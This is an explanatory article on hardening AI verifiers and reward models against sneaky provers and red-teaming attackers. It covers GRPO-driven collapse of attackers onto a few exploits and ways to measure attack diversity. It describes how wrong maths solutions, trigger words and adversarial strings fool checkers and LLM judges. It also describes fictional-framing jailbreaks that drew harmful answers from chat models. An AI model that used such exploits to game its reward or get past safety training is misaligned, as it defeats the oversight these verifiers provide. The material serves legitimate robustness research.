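# Using Diverse Attackers to Harden AI Verifiers

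## How a verifier is hardened, and how it can end up patched in only a few places

A verifier is a machine-learning model that judges whether a piece of work is correct. For example, given a maths problem and a proposed solution, it returns a score, which is compared with a threshold or with other solutions' scores to reach a verdict. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, are verifiers, and so are language models prompted to act as judges. Developers use verifiers because human checking is slow and expensive, and because judging a solution should be easier than producing one.

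Learned verifiers make mistakes, and the most important kind here is the false positive, in which the verifier accepts wrong work. A weakness is the flaw inside the verifier that causes a false positive. For example, the verifier may never check units. An exploit is a reusable way to trigger a weakness, such as writing solutions that add hours to minutes. An attacker is any model or search process that looks for inputs on which the verifier gives the wrong verdict, and its attack success rate is the share of its attempts that succeed.

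Hardening a model means training it further on attacks against it. For a verifier, this happens in a loop. An attacker produces wrong solutions that the current verifier accepts, and someone with an answer key labels them as wrong. The verifier then trains on these along with correct solutions, so that it does not simply learn to reject everything. Then a new attacker looks for wrong solutions that the updated verifier accepts.

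The attacker is often a language model too, and it learns by reinforcement learning. It produces many outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of output that earned more. A prover is a model that writes solutions for a verifier to check. A helpful prover earns reward when the verifier accepts its correct solutions, and a sneaky prover earns reward when the verifier accepts its incorrect ones.

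Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more frequent, so if one exploit earns high reward early on, the sneaky prover can come to produce mostly that exploit. The verifier's next batch of training examples is then largely the same exploit in different words. The verifier may learn to block it while its other weaknesses remain. This is called narrow patching, and diverse attackers are used in the hope of preventing it.

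### Soundness, and why a sample of attacks cannot establish it

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from the study of interactive proofs in complexity theory. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a trustworthy verifier that has limited computing power. Anil, Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day built a common framework that covers prover-verifier games and several other protocols.

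A protocol is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound if no prover can make the verifier accept a false one. For maths solutions, let v(x, z) be the score from 0 to 1 that the verifier gives to solution z of problem x. Soundness then requires v(x, z) = 0 for every problem x and every incorrect solution z, no matter who wrote the solution or how hard it was to find.

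Training works on something much smaller, namely the verifier's average error on the solutions that particular provers happened to write. Sort the incorrect solutions by exploit, and their part of that average is

L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

where pₖ is the share of the training attacks that use exploit k, and Lₖ is the verifier's average error on them. An exploit that no prover wrote has pₖ = 0, so Lₖ can be as large as it likes while L falls to zero. The verifier might still handle such attacks properly, if it learned a real check from the others and did not merely memorise what they looked like. Nothing in the training loss guarantees it. A single accepted wrong solution refutes soundness, and no number of rejected ones proves it.

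Anil and colleagues proved a theorem that connects the game to soundness, but under assumptions that a practical loop doesn't meet. They compared versions of the game by which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best policy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, and the prover then replies as well as it possibly can, the stable outcomes of the game are exactly the complete and sound protocols. This result requires the prover to give its best reply on every problem. A prover that has settled on one profitable exploit falls well short of that, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a verifier that beats it is sound.

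Anil and colleagues also warned against trusting a verifier's accuracy during training, since the verifier may have learned to spot some feature of the prover's messages that gives away the label, without checking anything. To test for this, they froze the verifier and attacked it with more resources, either by training the prover further or by optimising its messages directly. In one test the verifier had to name the colour of a small plus sign in an image, but it could see only part of the image and relied on the prover to tell it where to look. Against directly optimised messages, the frozen verifier kept a precision of 0.99 (99 per cent of its positive verdicts were right), while a verifier trained alongside an always cooperative prover scored 0. Even though these were toy networks, they acknowledged that wrong proofs the verifier would accept might exist and be hard to find.

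The same reservation applies to tests with much newer models. In an experiment from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had not been hardened or warned. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1 per cent). It did so in 18 of 198 (9.1 per cent) when the prompt also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, but chance could explain the difference. The experimenters do not treat either rate as a bound on how often the verifier can be fooled, because they tried only two specified strategies and an adaptive prover could have others.

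### The OpenAI experiment of 2024

The best-known version of the hardening loop is an OpenAI experiment that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues described in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their immediate aim was to make solutions readable. When they trained a large model only to get correct answers, its solutions became so strange that human contractors, given 45 seconds for each, judged them less accurately than before. So they trained the large model to convince a small verifier instead. The task was grade-school word problems with known answers. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the team expressed a verifier's size as a fraction of the prover's pretraining compute.

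Their relaxed definition of soundness covers only sneaky provers from the same model family as the helpful one. In practice, they required only a low false-positive rate on attacks that a limited amount of optimisation could find.

Each round began by training the verifier to score correct solutions to a problem higher than incorrect ones. In round 0, all the solutions came from the base prover, before any reinforcement learning. In later rounds, the team replaced some of them with solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, keeping the number of solutions per problem fixed. Each earlier prover contributed an equal share, half correct and half incorrect. Both models restarted from their original weights every round, so only this mixture carried over from one round to the next. The verifier in round 4 therefore still trained on solutions that used an exploit from round 1.

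The prover then trained against that round's verifier on a separate half of the problems. One language model played both the helpful and the sneaky role, depending on its prompt. Each solution's reward depended on how its verifier score compared with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution below the average received −1, regardless of its role or correctness. A solution above the average received its margin over the average as a reward if it suited the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky), or the same amount as a penalty if it did not. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because training behaved better when convincingness took priority over suiting the role.

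In the first few rounds, the sneaky role eventually produced wrong solutions that scored at least as well as the helpful role's correct ones, but this took more training steps as the rounds went on. The errors also became subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while a later one might be sound except for one error in translating the problem into an equation.

The growing number of steps could have meant that the verifier was becoming more robust, or that the helpful role was limiting the sneaky one, since the two shared one set of weights. The team therefore trained separate provers that were only ever sneaky and used them for three test attacks.

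- One attacker kept the training reward and lost only its helpful twin, which isolated the effect of the shared weights.
- Another earned the verifier's score for a wrong solution and a fixed penalty for a correct one. Kirchner and colleagues call this the correctness-gated reward.
- The last earned the verifier's score and nothing else, with no requirement to be wrong. This is ordinary over-optimisation of a reward model, and they call it goodharting.

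The first two kinds of attack counted as successful once 95 per cent of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. A goodharting attack counted as successful once fewer than 20 per cent of its solutions were correct. The team ran these attacks on verifiers from five rounds. No attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers of relative size 0.01 from rounds after round 0. The attacker with the training reward and the goodharting attacker could still exploit verifiers of relative size 0.001 until round 4.

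This is real evidence that hardening made the verifier more difficult to attack, but weaker evidence about how many weaknesses it fixed. The test measured how many steps an attacker needed to succeed, not how many different exploits were available, and a determined attacker could exceed the 8,000-step limit. All three attackers were also the same kind of prover and learned from the same verifier's scores, though with different reward formulas. Kirchner and colleagues describe their test attacks as "far from complete" and say there is no simple way to find out whether a verifier withstands every sneaky prover in the family. They recommend adding common attacks from the wider robustness literature.

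One of their side experiments comes closer to showing narrow patching. They hardened another set of verifiers for several rounds using only the goodharting reward, with no sneaky role, and these became harder to over-optimise in the way they had trained against. When the team attacked two of them (relative sizes 0.001 and 0.003) with provers trained on the other two rewards, robustness had improved in some cases but not others.

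The verifier's size also affected training. When the verifier had 0.0001 of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated into filler. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they could not rule out poor settings as the cause.

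Kirchner and colleagues' attempt to use the correctness-gated reward for the whole training loop went badly. The number of steps before the sneaky prover succeeded fell from round 1 to round 3 and only began to rise from round 5. They hypothesised that the two roles had quickly drifted into distinct styles. If helpful solutions are nearly all correct and sneaky ones nearly all wrong, a verifier can then score well by recognising which role wrote a solution. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to tell helpful from sneaky solutions. Under the original reward, it separated the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than guessing by the last. Under the correctness-gated reward, the roles stayed easy to separate throughout. Anil and colleagues had warned about this kind of "tell". A verifier that relies on it has not fixed its weaknesses, and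 a sneaky prover that wrote in the helpful style would get past it. Kirchner and colleagues add that more tuning or more rounds might have changed the outcome.

### What the decoupled game changed

Because it also had to be readable, OpenAI's helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to remove it by dividing the prover's job between two models. They first train a solver to get the right answer, then stop training it. A translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that the verifier can check, keeping the same answer. It competes against a sneaky translator, which writes convincing arguments for wrong answers.

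Two of Kim and Lee's changes affect hardening. First, they give the sneaky translator the true answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid, and its training can focus on being convincing. Second, their mixture of past attacks favours recent ones, with the weight doubling every round. By round 2, the newest translators supply four-sevenths of the verifier's training data and the original ones supply one-seventh, whereas Kirchner and colleagues gave earlier rounds equal shares. Kim and Lee also state soundness over all possible solutions, not just those from a particular family of provers, but their training still samples attacks, as the older game did.

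Kim and Lee's system scored 56.9 per cent on grade-school maths, against 57.0 for the solver alone and 22.3 for their own reconstruction of the ordinary game. They concede that the reconstruction lacked a step of free reasoning before the written proof, which may account for some of the gap. They give much less evidence about robustness. The hardened model was a small Qwen2 verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, and they infer that it improved because the sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first. They report no attack from outside the loop.

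### Why a few systematic errors matter when the verifier supplies the reward

A verifier that only grades finished work can be useful even if it makes occasional mistakes. It has to meet a higher standard when its verdicts are used as the reward for training another model, and in that case the pattern of its mistakes matters more than their number.

Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, regardless of what the answers look like. A right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. As long as the difference, 1 − a − b, is positive, training still pushes towards right answers, only more slowly. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give this calculation in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of flawed verifiers. The calculation fails once acceptance depends on a feature the model in training can produce at will. A wrong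 answer with that feature earns as much as a right one, so training no longer favours right answers.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, measured the difference directly by planting one error at a time in a perfect rule-based checker for sums with decimals and training small language models on its verdicts. The experiment shows how an unpatched weakness affects a model that learns from the checker, but it did not involve hardening a verifier. The table gives the percentage of fresh problems that each model solved in a single attempt after training.

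| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Half of them, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Those within 10 per cent of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Those containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Those containing a certain word from programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two trigger words did different damage because the model tended to follow each with different behavior. After the polite opener, it mostly went on to reason normally. After the programming word, it wrote code and then made up the code's output, and training reinforced that.

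The verifier's error rate before training did not predict the outcome well. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted, so that it lay on only one side of the true value. This made the verifier more accurate before training, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. A team that hardens a verifier until its average error is low may therefore learn little about whether the remaining errors are dangerous.

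Some weaknesses don't matter because the model in training never finds them. Egashira and colleagues saw this with an instruction-tuned model that did not write the programming word and learned as if the checker were perfect. Gupta and Joshi describe faulty unit tests that inflated a coding model's reward without changing its accuracy on new problems. They caution that the evidence is narrow: 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

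One of the surveyed studies hardened a language-model judge. The researchers searched for short strings that made the judge approve wrong answers, fine-tuned the judge on them, and then used it to supply rewards. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and hardening prevented all eight of the breakdowns that the original judge had caused. But when the researchers searched again from scratch, they found new strings that made the hardened judges accept between 8.75 and 31 per cent of wrong answers.

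### An invented verifier with five weaknesses

The example below helps distinguish the quantities. It lists five weaknesses of a hypothetical verifier of maths solutions, and all the numbers are invented.

| Weakness | What the verifier fails to check | Exploiting solutions it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whether units agree | 60% |
| B | Whether each step follows from the one before | 40% |
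| C | Whether rounding came too early | 30% |
| D | Whether the solution covers every case | 20% |
| E | Whether the equation matches the words of the problem | 10% |

In this example, no wrong solution exploits more than one weakness, and the verifier rejects any that exploit none. An attacker that spreads its attempts evenly across the five weaknesses succeeds 32 per cent of the time, the average of their rates. A sneaky prover rewarded only for success does best by writing only unit errors, which succeed 60 per cent of the time. If the verifier is hardened on that prover's output until it catches every unit error, and the other weaknesses stay the same, the prover's success rate drops from 60 per cent to zero. However, the attacker that spreads its attempts evenly still succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and a new sneaky prover that exploits only B succeeds 40 per cent of the time. In a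 real verifier, the other rates would probably change too, in either direction, since learning to check units might affect how it checks solutions in general.

A weakness that works less than 100 per cent of the time also affects an honest solver and a sneaky prover differently. When Egashira and colleagues made their programming-word error fire only half the time, the model in training no longer exploited it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker, probably because a right answer was rewarded every time and the exploit only half the time. By that logic, B to E may do little harm to a solver on problems within its ability. A sneaky prover gets no reward for being right, so even a weakness that works one time in ten is worth exploiting once the better ones are gone.

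## Checking whether the attacker has collapsed onto a few exploits

A sneaky prover collapses when its output narrows to a few exploits. Collapse is easy to miss because the prover's success rate usually keeps rising during it, and some common measures of variety hardly change.

### Why a reward for success alone narrows the attacker

Many recent attackers train with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to improve a model's maths. PPO, an older method, trains a second model of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

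For an attacker trained against a verifier, a round of GRPO goes like this:

1. The attacker writes a group of wrong solutions to the same problem.
2. The verifier judges each one. The reward rᵢ of attack i is 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not.
3. Each attack receives an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + η), where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
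4. The update makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) of attacks with a positive advantage more likely, and those of attacks with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the incentive for large changes and a penalty for drifting from a reference model slow this down.
5. The updated attacker writes the next group.

Suppose a group has 16 attacks. If only one succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. If eight succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. If 15 succeed, each success gets only about +0.26, and the one failure gets about −3.9. If all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. A lone early success therefore has a large effect on the attacker, whatever exploit it used. Late in training, the few attacks that still try something unreliable get the largest penalties.

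The formula distinguishes attacks only by whether they succeed, so eight successful attacks that all add hours to minutes score the same as eight that each use a different exploit.

Exploits A to E, which target the invented verifier's five weaknesses, succeed 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. An attacker that uses them equally often succeeds 32 per cent of the time on average. A and B do better than that, so they tend to become more frequent while the others become rarer. The attacker's average then rises to 41 per cent, which puts B below average too, and from then on only A becomes more frequent.

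The table shows how fast the attacker could collapse if every round multiplied each exploit's share of the attacks by its success rate, then rescaled the shares to total 100 per cent. The number of effective families is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. It equals 5 when five exploits are equally common and 1 when a single exploit makes up all the attacks.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | Effective families | Attacks that succeed |
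|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5.0 | 32% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.9 | 41% |
| 3 | 68.4% | 20.3% | 8.5% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 1.9 | 52% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 11.3% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 1.3 | 57% |

After five rounds the attacker looks much better, since it succeeds 57 per cent of the time. But if a verifier were hardened on its attacks, only three or four in every thousand would use D, and almost none would use E.

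This rule is a simplification. GRPO changes the shares of exploits only indirectly, by changing token probabilities, and the learning rate affects the pace. The rule also assumes that the verifier stays the same. If the verifier learned to block A, the ranking would change.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a more exact version for policy-gradient methods, the class that includes GRPO. They track entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With a simplifying assumption, the change in entropy after an update is proportional to

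−E[A(a) · L(a) · π(a)]

where π(a) is the probability of token a, A(a) is its advantage, L(a) is the amount by which its log-probability exceeds the average, and E is the average over the tokens the model might choose. Rewarding a token that was already likely therefore lowers entropy, and rewarding an unlikely one raises it. An attacker need not narrow from its first step. It narrows once the attacks that win are the ones it already tends to write.

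Petrenko and colleagues also found that software can make this worse. Common training code rounds the model's outputs to a 16-bit format called bfloat16. The rounding biases the ratio between a token's new and old probability upwards, which holds back increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. They fix this by computing the ratios in full precision, which is worth trying before concluding that the reward caused a collapse. However, they trained models on reasoning and agent tasks, not as attackers.

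### The collapse in AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed a collapse in a real attacker in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their method, AdvGRPO, uses GRPO for red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. The attacker writes prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a chat model, the defender. In the full version, attacker and defender train in turns, ten steps each. GPT-4.1 scores how far the defender's answer satisfies the harmful request and whether the attacker's prompt is coherent, on topic and in line with an assigned strategy. No part of the reward depends on whether the attacks differ from one another.

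To study the collapse, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker for 200 steps against a fixed target, GPT-4.1. The attacker succeeded 83.9 per cent of the time, but it almost always presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel and varied only the phrasing.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies from work on entropy. The first was an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of tokens spread out. They applied it to the first five tokens of each attack, where the attacker settles on its strategy. The bonus raised the final token entropy from 1.02 to 1.60 and reduced word overlap between attacks, but the success rate fell to 73.4 per cent. The attacker now also wrote as a documentary maker, a security consultant or a training course designer. They still count these as one narrow set of strategies, because each wraps the harmful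 request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. A slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent. The second remedy rescales the updates so that they leave entropy roughly unchanged. It did not lower the success rate, but the attacker kept using the thriller framing.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward causes the attacker's strategies to collapse, and that restoring variety probably needs a signal defined on strategies rather than tokens. This fits the formula above, in which entropy concerns only the next token, because the same exploit can be worded in many ways. However, they judged that the strategies had stayed narrow by reading samples, not by counting.

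The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model that trained against the AdvGRPO attacker became much safer on some tests than on others. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Test set | Before hardening | After hardening against the 14-billion-parameter attacker |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% |
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial part | 85.9% | 21.2% |
| DAN, jailbreaks collected from real users | 39.3% | 24.0% |

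Attack success fell by more than 90 per cent on WildGuardTest but by only about 40 per cent on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks used in training may explain the difference. They stopped hardening when the attack reward levelled off, partly to avoid overfitting the defender to its attacker's few strategies. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not harden a second defender against a more varied attacker. A rival method, AdvGame, cut the success rate of DAN attacks on the same chat model to 10.3 per cent, so a lower rate was possible. But AdvGame uses a different training algorithm, so its better result can't be credited to more varied attacks.

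### Measuring how much diversity survives training

"Narrow" needs a number before anyone can monitor it. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce the AdvGRPO collapse and proposed a measure called attack diversity retention (ADR). A separate model, the encoder, turns each attack into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content lie close together. For each harmful request b, d_b(u) is the average cosine distance between all pairs of valid attacks on that request after u attacker updates. Then

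ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

where d_b(0) is the spread of the untrained attacker's attacks on the same request. An ADR of 1 means that the attacker has kept all of its initial spread, and 0.75 means that it has lost a quarter. The comparison stays within each request, so an attacker can't appear diverse merely because it had different things to ask for. For a verifier of maths solutions, b would be a problem.

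Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker against a small chat model, Phi-4-mini. The attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 requests, and its reward was 1 if a classifier judged the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. After every two attacker updates, Tava hardened the chat model on some of the successful attacks. Tava computed ADR from separate sets of eight attacks on each of 26 other requests.

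Tava defined reduced diversity in advance: ADR and its whole 95 per cent interval had to be below 0.75, and the attacker had to remain effective. Three runs, each with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, met this definition at the end, with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. None had met it at the checks after rounds 4 and 8. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded rose from 4 per cent or less to between 58 and 85 per cent, so a developer who tracked only success would have missed the loss of diversity.

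The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain for two reasons. Tava decided to stop after seeing the intervals fall below 0.75, which can make the result look firmer than it is. The attacks also grew longer during training, and the encoder already placed long attacks closer together before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final ADRs were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so the drop was smaller but still there.

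### Where the narrowing begins

To find which part of the loop causes the collapse, Tava (2026) compared three versions of the same set-up, or arms, in a follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Each arm ran for 24 iterations of one batch of attacks and one attacker update. The chat model was hardened after every second iteration in the co-trained arm, as before, and never changed in the frozen arm. The third arm was the same as the co-trained one, except that the attacker's peak learning rate was halved. The success rates below are comparable because they are measured against the untrained chat model in all three arms.

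| Arm | ADR, iteration 12 | ADR, iteration 24 | Attacks that succeed, iteration 12 | Attacks that succeed, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

At iteration 12, hardening the chat model seems to have protected the attacker's diversity, and halving the learning rate seems to have preserved nearly all of it. By iteration 24, the frozen and co-trained arms are almost level, and the half-rate arm has lost about 30 per cent of its diversity. Part of the half-rate arm's early advantage came from slow learning. When Tava grouped checkpoints by success rate, average ADR at 40 to 50 per cent success was 0.93 in the co-trained arm, 0.75 in the half-rate arm and 0.68 in the frozen arm, though only one to four checkpoints per arm fell in that range.

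Diversity in the co-trained arm rose before it fell. Its ADR stayed above 1 from iteration 3 to iteration 9, peaking at 1.138 at iteration 7. At iteration 8, at least one of eight attacks succeeded on 92 per cent of the requests. Anyone checking then would have concluded that the attacker was strong and more varied than at the start. Two of the three earlier runs showed a similar rise, to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two.

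The analysis by Petrenko and colleagues suggests an explanation. Only about 4 per cent of the untrained attacker's attempts succeeded, so the early successes may often have been attacks that it rarely wrote, and rewarding rare attacks makes its output more varied. Another possible explanation is that an attacker switching from one main exploit to another uses both for a while. In Tava's earlier runs, which fit this explanation, most successful attacks at first asked for the harmful content in another form, such as a translation or a list, but by the end most used a hypothetical or fictional framing. Tava did not measure how updates changed the probability of particular attacks, so neither explanation has been tested directly.

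Tava considered six possible causes of the narrowing:

- **Defender adaptation.** A hardened defender blocks old attacks and might leave the attacker with few that work. But the frozen arm narrowed without any hardening, and sooner. Hardening seems to have delayed the collapse by about six iterations.
- **Success edge.** Some attacks may work better than others against an unchanged defender and judge, and an attacker that follows success will then concentrate on them. In every arm, an attack succeeded about 10 to 15 percentage points more often if the most similar attack in the previous batch had succeeded.
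- **Reward reinforcement.** The reward could make winning attacks more common, so that the next batch contains more of them. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the valid attacks as a whole.
- **Row cap.** Each update used at most 512 of the 1,170 to 1,490 attacks with a non-zero advantage, and this selection could have favoured some kinds. It was random, and the selected attacks were about as varied as the rest. Tava rules this cause out.
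- **Update size.** A few very large updates might have pushed the attacker into a corner. The half-rate arm had only small updates and narrowed anyway, though large early ones could have given the frozen arm a head start.
- **Measurement.** ADR might fall merely because attacks grow longer. Adjusting for length raised the final values by between 0.05 and 0.14, so length explains part of the drop.

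Tava concludes that the narrowing starts between the judge's score and the next batch of attacks, where differences in success rate set its direction and the reward amplifies it. The five-weakness calculation combines the same two factors by feeding unequal success rates into the next round's shares. But the evidence is correlational, because Tava never changed the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped. In the earlier runs, a strategy's over-representation among the winners also barely predicted whether its share would grow in the next iteration (correlations of 0.147, 0.085 and −0.009).

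Each arm ran once, with one random seed. The frozen and co-trained arms had identical settings for their first two iterations, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16, so chance has a large effect early on. A single classifier decided which attacks succeeded, and no human checked its decisions, so the higher success rate could reflect the classifier's quirks rather than a weakness in the chat model.

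For anyone hardening a verifier, the most important limitation is that the defender was trained only lightly. Each defender update took about 12 optimisation steps on at most 96 examples. The chat model learned those examples almost perfectly, but in the last four iterations of the co-trained arm, 57 to 65 per cent of training attacks still succeeded against it. The hardening therefore never blocked the attacker's most common approach. If it had, the attacker would have had to find another, and might then have moved through a series of narrow exploits. Tava's results don't show whether that would happen.

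### Measures that disagree

A developer who wants to detect collapse has several things to count, and in Tava's data they often point in different directions.

Word overlap and openings give the most sharply conflicting results. Tava measured word overlap by comparing the sets of three-word sequences in attacks on the same request, where a distance of 1 means that two attacks share no sequence. The average distance was 0.95 at iteration 1 and stayed within about 4 per cent of that in every arm throughout the experiment. Meanwhile, one four-word opening came to dominate. In the co-trained arm, the most common opening covered 7 to 16 per cent of training attacks in iterations 7 to 11 and 83 to 88 per cent in iterations 21 to 24. In those later iterations, it covered 80 to 92 per cent in the frozen arm and 62 to 77 per cent in the half-rate arm.

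Arithmetic explains how both can be true. A 50-word attack contains 48 three-word sequences. If two such attacks share only a four-word opening, they have two of their 94 distinct sequences in common, and the distance between them is 0.98. A measure like this can't detect a shared opening, let alone a shared exploit worded differently each time.

The spread of the opening also gives a rough check on the rule that multiplies shares by success rates. In the co-trained arm, the odds of an attack using the most common opening grew by a factor of about 1.3 per iteration between the two periods. Under the rule, the odds should be multiplied each iteration by the success rate of attacks with the opening divided by the success rate of the others. Tava found that this ratio was about 1.7 in iterations 7 to 12 (35 against 21 per cent) and about 1.2 in iterations 19 to 24 (62 against 52), so the observed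 growth lies between the two. The most common opening may have changed over that time, so this checks only the order of magnitude, but the rule doesn't look far off.

Strategy labels can mislead in the other direction. Tava's software assigned each successful attack to the nearest of seven described strategies. At the end of the first study, run 1 had 79 per cent of its successes in one strategy, or about 1.6 effective families, while run 3 had spread its successes over four strategies, or about 3.9 effective families. Yet both runs had an ADR of 0.63. In one of the three runs, the attacker began using more strategies, raising the number of effective families from 2.5 to 3.6, but its attacks on the same request with the same label became more alike.

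Token entropy can rise by more than half while the exploits stay the same, as the AdvGRPO experiment showed. Researchers who train reasoning models also disagree about how informative it is. Petrenko and colleagues found that models that kept higher entropy throughout training ended up more accurate, and they recommend monitoring entropy continuously. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the link between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task, so entropy is not a reliable proxy for performance. Entropy is easy to record, and a steep fall is a reason to look at the attacks, but a steady value doesn't rule out collapse.

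The success rate can stop being informative. By iteration 24, every request in all three of Tava's arms had at least one successful attack out of eight, but the share of individual attacks that succeeded ranged from 53 to 84 per cent.

These results all come from attacks on chat models. The feedback in GRPO doesn't depend on what the attacker is trying to fool, so a sneaky prover trained the same way should face the same pressure to collapse. How quickly it would collapse is harder to predict, because a verifier's weaknesses may vary more or less than a chat model's in how easy they are to exploit.

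### What to log

The following records would let a developer notice a collapse during hardening. Most of them cost little once the attacks are stored.

- Every attack, with its problem, the verifier's score, the correct label and its advantage. Tava could reanalyse 72 earlier updates only because the attacks and verdicts were on file.
- The share of individual attacks that succeed, against both the current verifier and a frozen copy of the original. Comparing the two shows whether the attacker is improving or the verifier is falling behind.
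- The share of attacks with the most common opening, and the share taken by each exploit, among all attacks and among the successful ones. The number of effective families sums up the exploit shares in one figure.
- ADR on a fixed set of problems kept out of training, together with the average length of the attacks and a version that compares only attacks of similar length.
- The spread of the successful attacks relative to the spread of all of them. In Tava's runs this ratio was below 1 from the first update, well before ADR had settled below 0.75.
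- Token entropy, as a cheap prompt to look more closely.
- A few dozen attacks from each round that a person has actually read. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that the framings had barely changed by reading samples, after the entropy figures had improved.

These checks should continue to the end of training, because in Tava's co-trained arm diversity was still above its starting level at iteration 9 but had nearly halved by iteration 24. They should also cover more than one seed.

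## Deciding whether two attacks exploit different weaknesses

A count of an attacker's exploits is only as reliable as the rule for deciding when two attacks are the same. Attacks can differ in their wording or form (surface diversity) or in the weaknesses they exploit (weakness diversity). A set of attacks can have a lot of one kind of diversity and very little of the other.

Comparing the text of two attacks is an unreliable way to tell whether they exploit the same weakness. A verifier that never checks units would accept a solution that adds 2 hours to 30 minutes and gets 32, and also one that adds 3 kilograms to 500 grams and gets 503. These solutions share almost no words, but they exploit the same missing check. Two solutions to a problem about a train journey might be identical except that one rounds the speed too early and the other leaves out the return trip. A program that compares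 texts will classify them as near-duplicates, although the verifier needs two different checks to catch them.

Surface diversity helps somewhat with hardening, because a verifier that sees the unit error in many wordings can't rely on memorising a phrase, but it does not prevent narrow patching.

### Word overlap, embedding distance and strategy labels

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the short word sequences in one text also occur in a set of reference texts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes Self-BLEU, the version common in red teaming, which uses the attacker's earlier attacks as the references. A low score means an attack repeats little of their wording, but a sneaky prover can lower the score by renaming variables and reordering sentences while keeping the same error.

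Embedding distance, which attack diversity retention also relies on, should be harder to satisfy, because rewording a text barely changes its embedding. Adding an unrelated paragraph does change it, though. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* warns that attacks with varied embeddings need not vary in style.

Strategy labels come closer to showing whether attacks exploit different weaknesses. A person or a model sorts the attacks into named categories, and the developer counts the categories. But a prover can present the same unit error as an estimate, a shortcut or a remembered formula, and a labeller that goes by presentation will count three strategies. Labels also have the same faults as embeddings when software assigns them by embedding distance, as in Tava. Tava did not measure how many strategies a human reader would have found.

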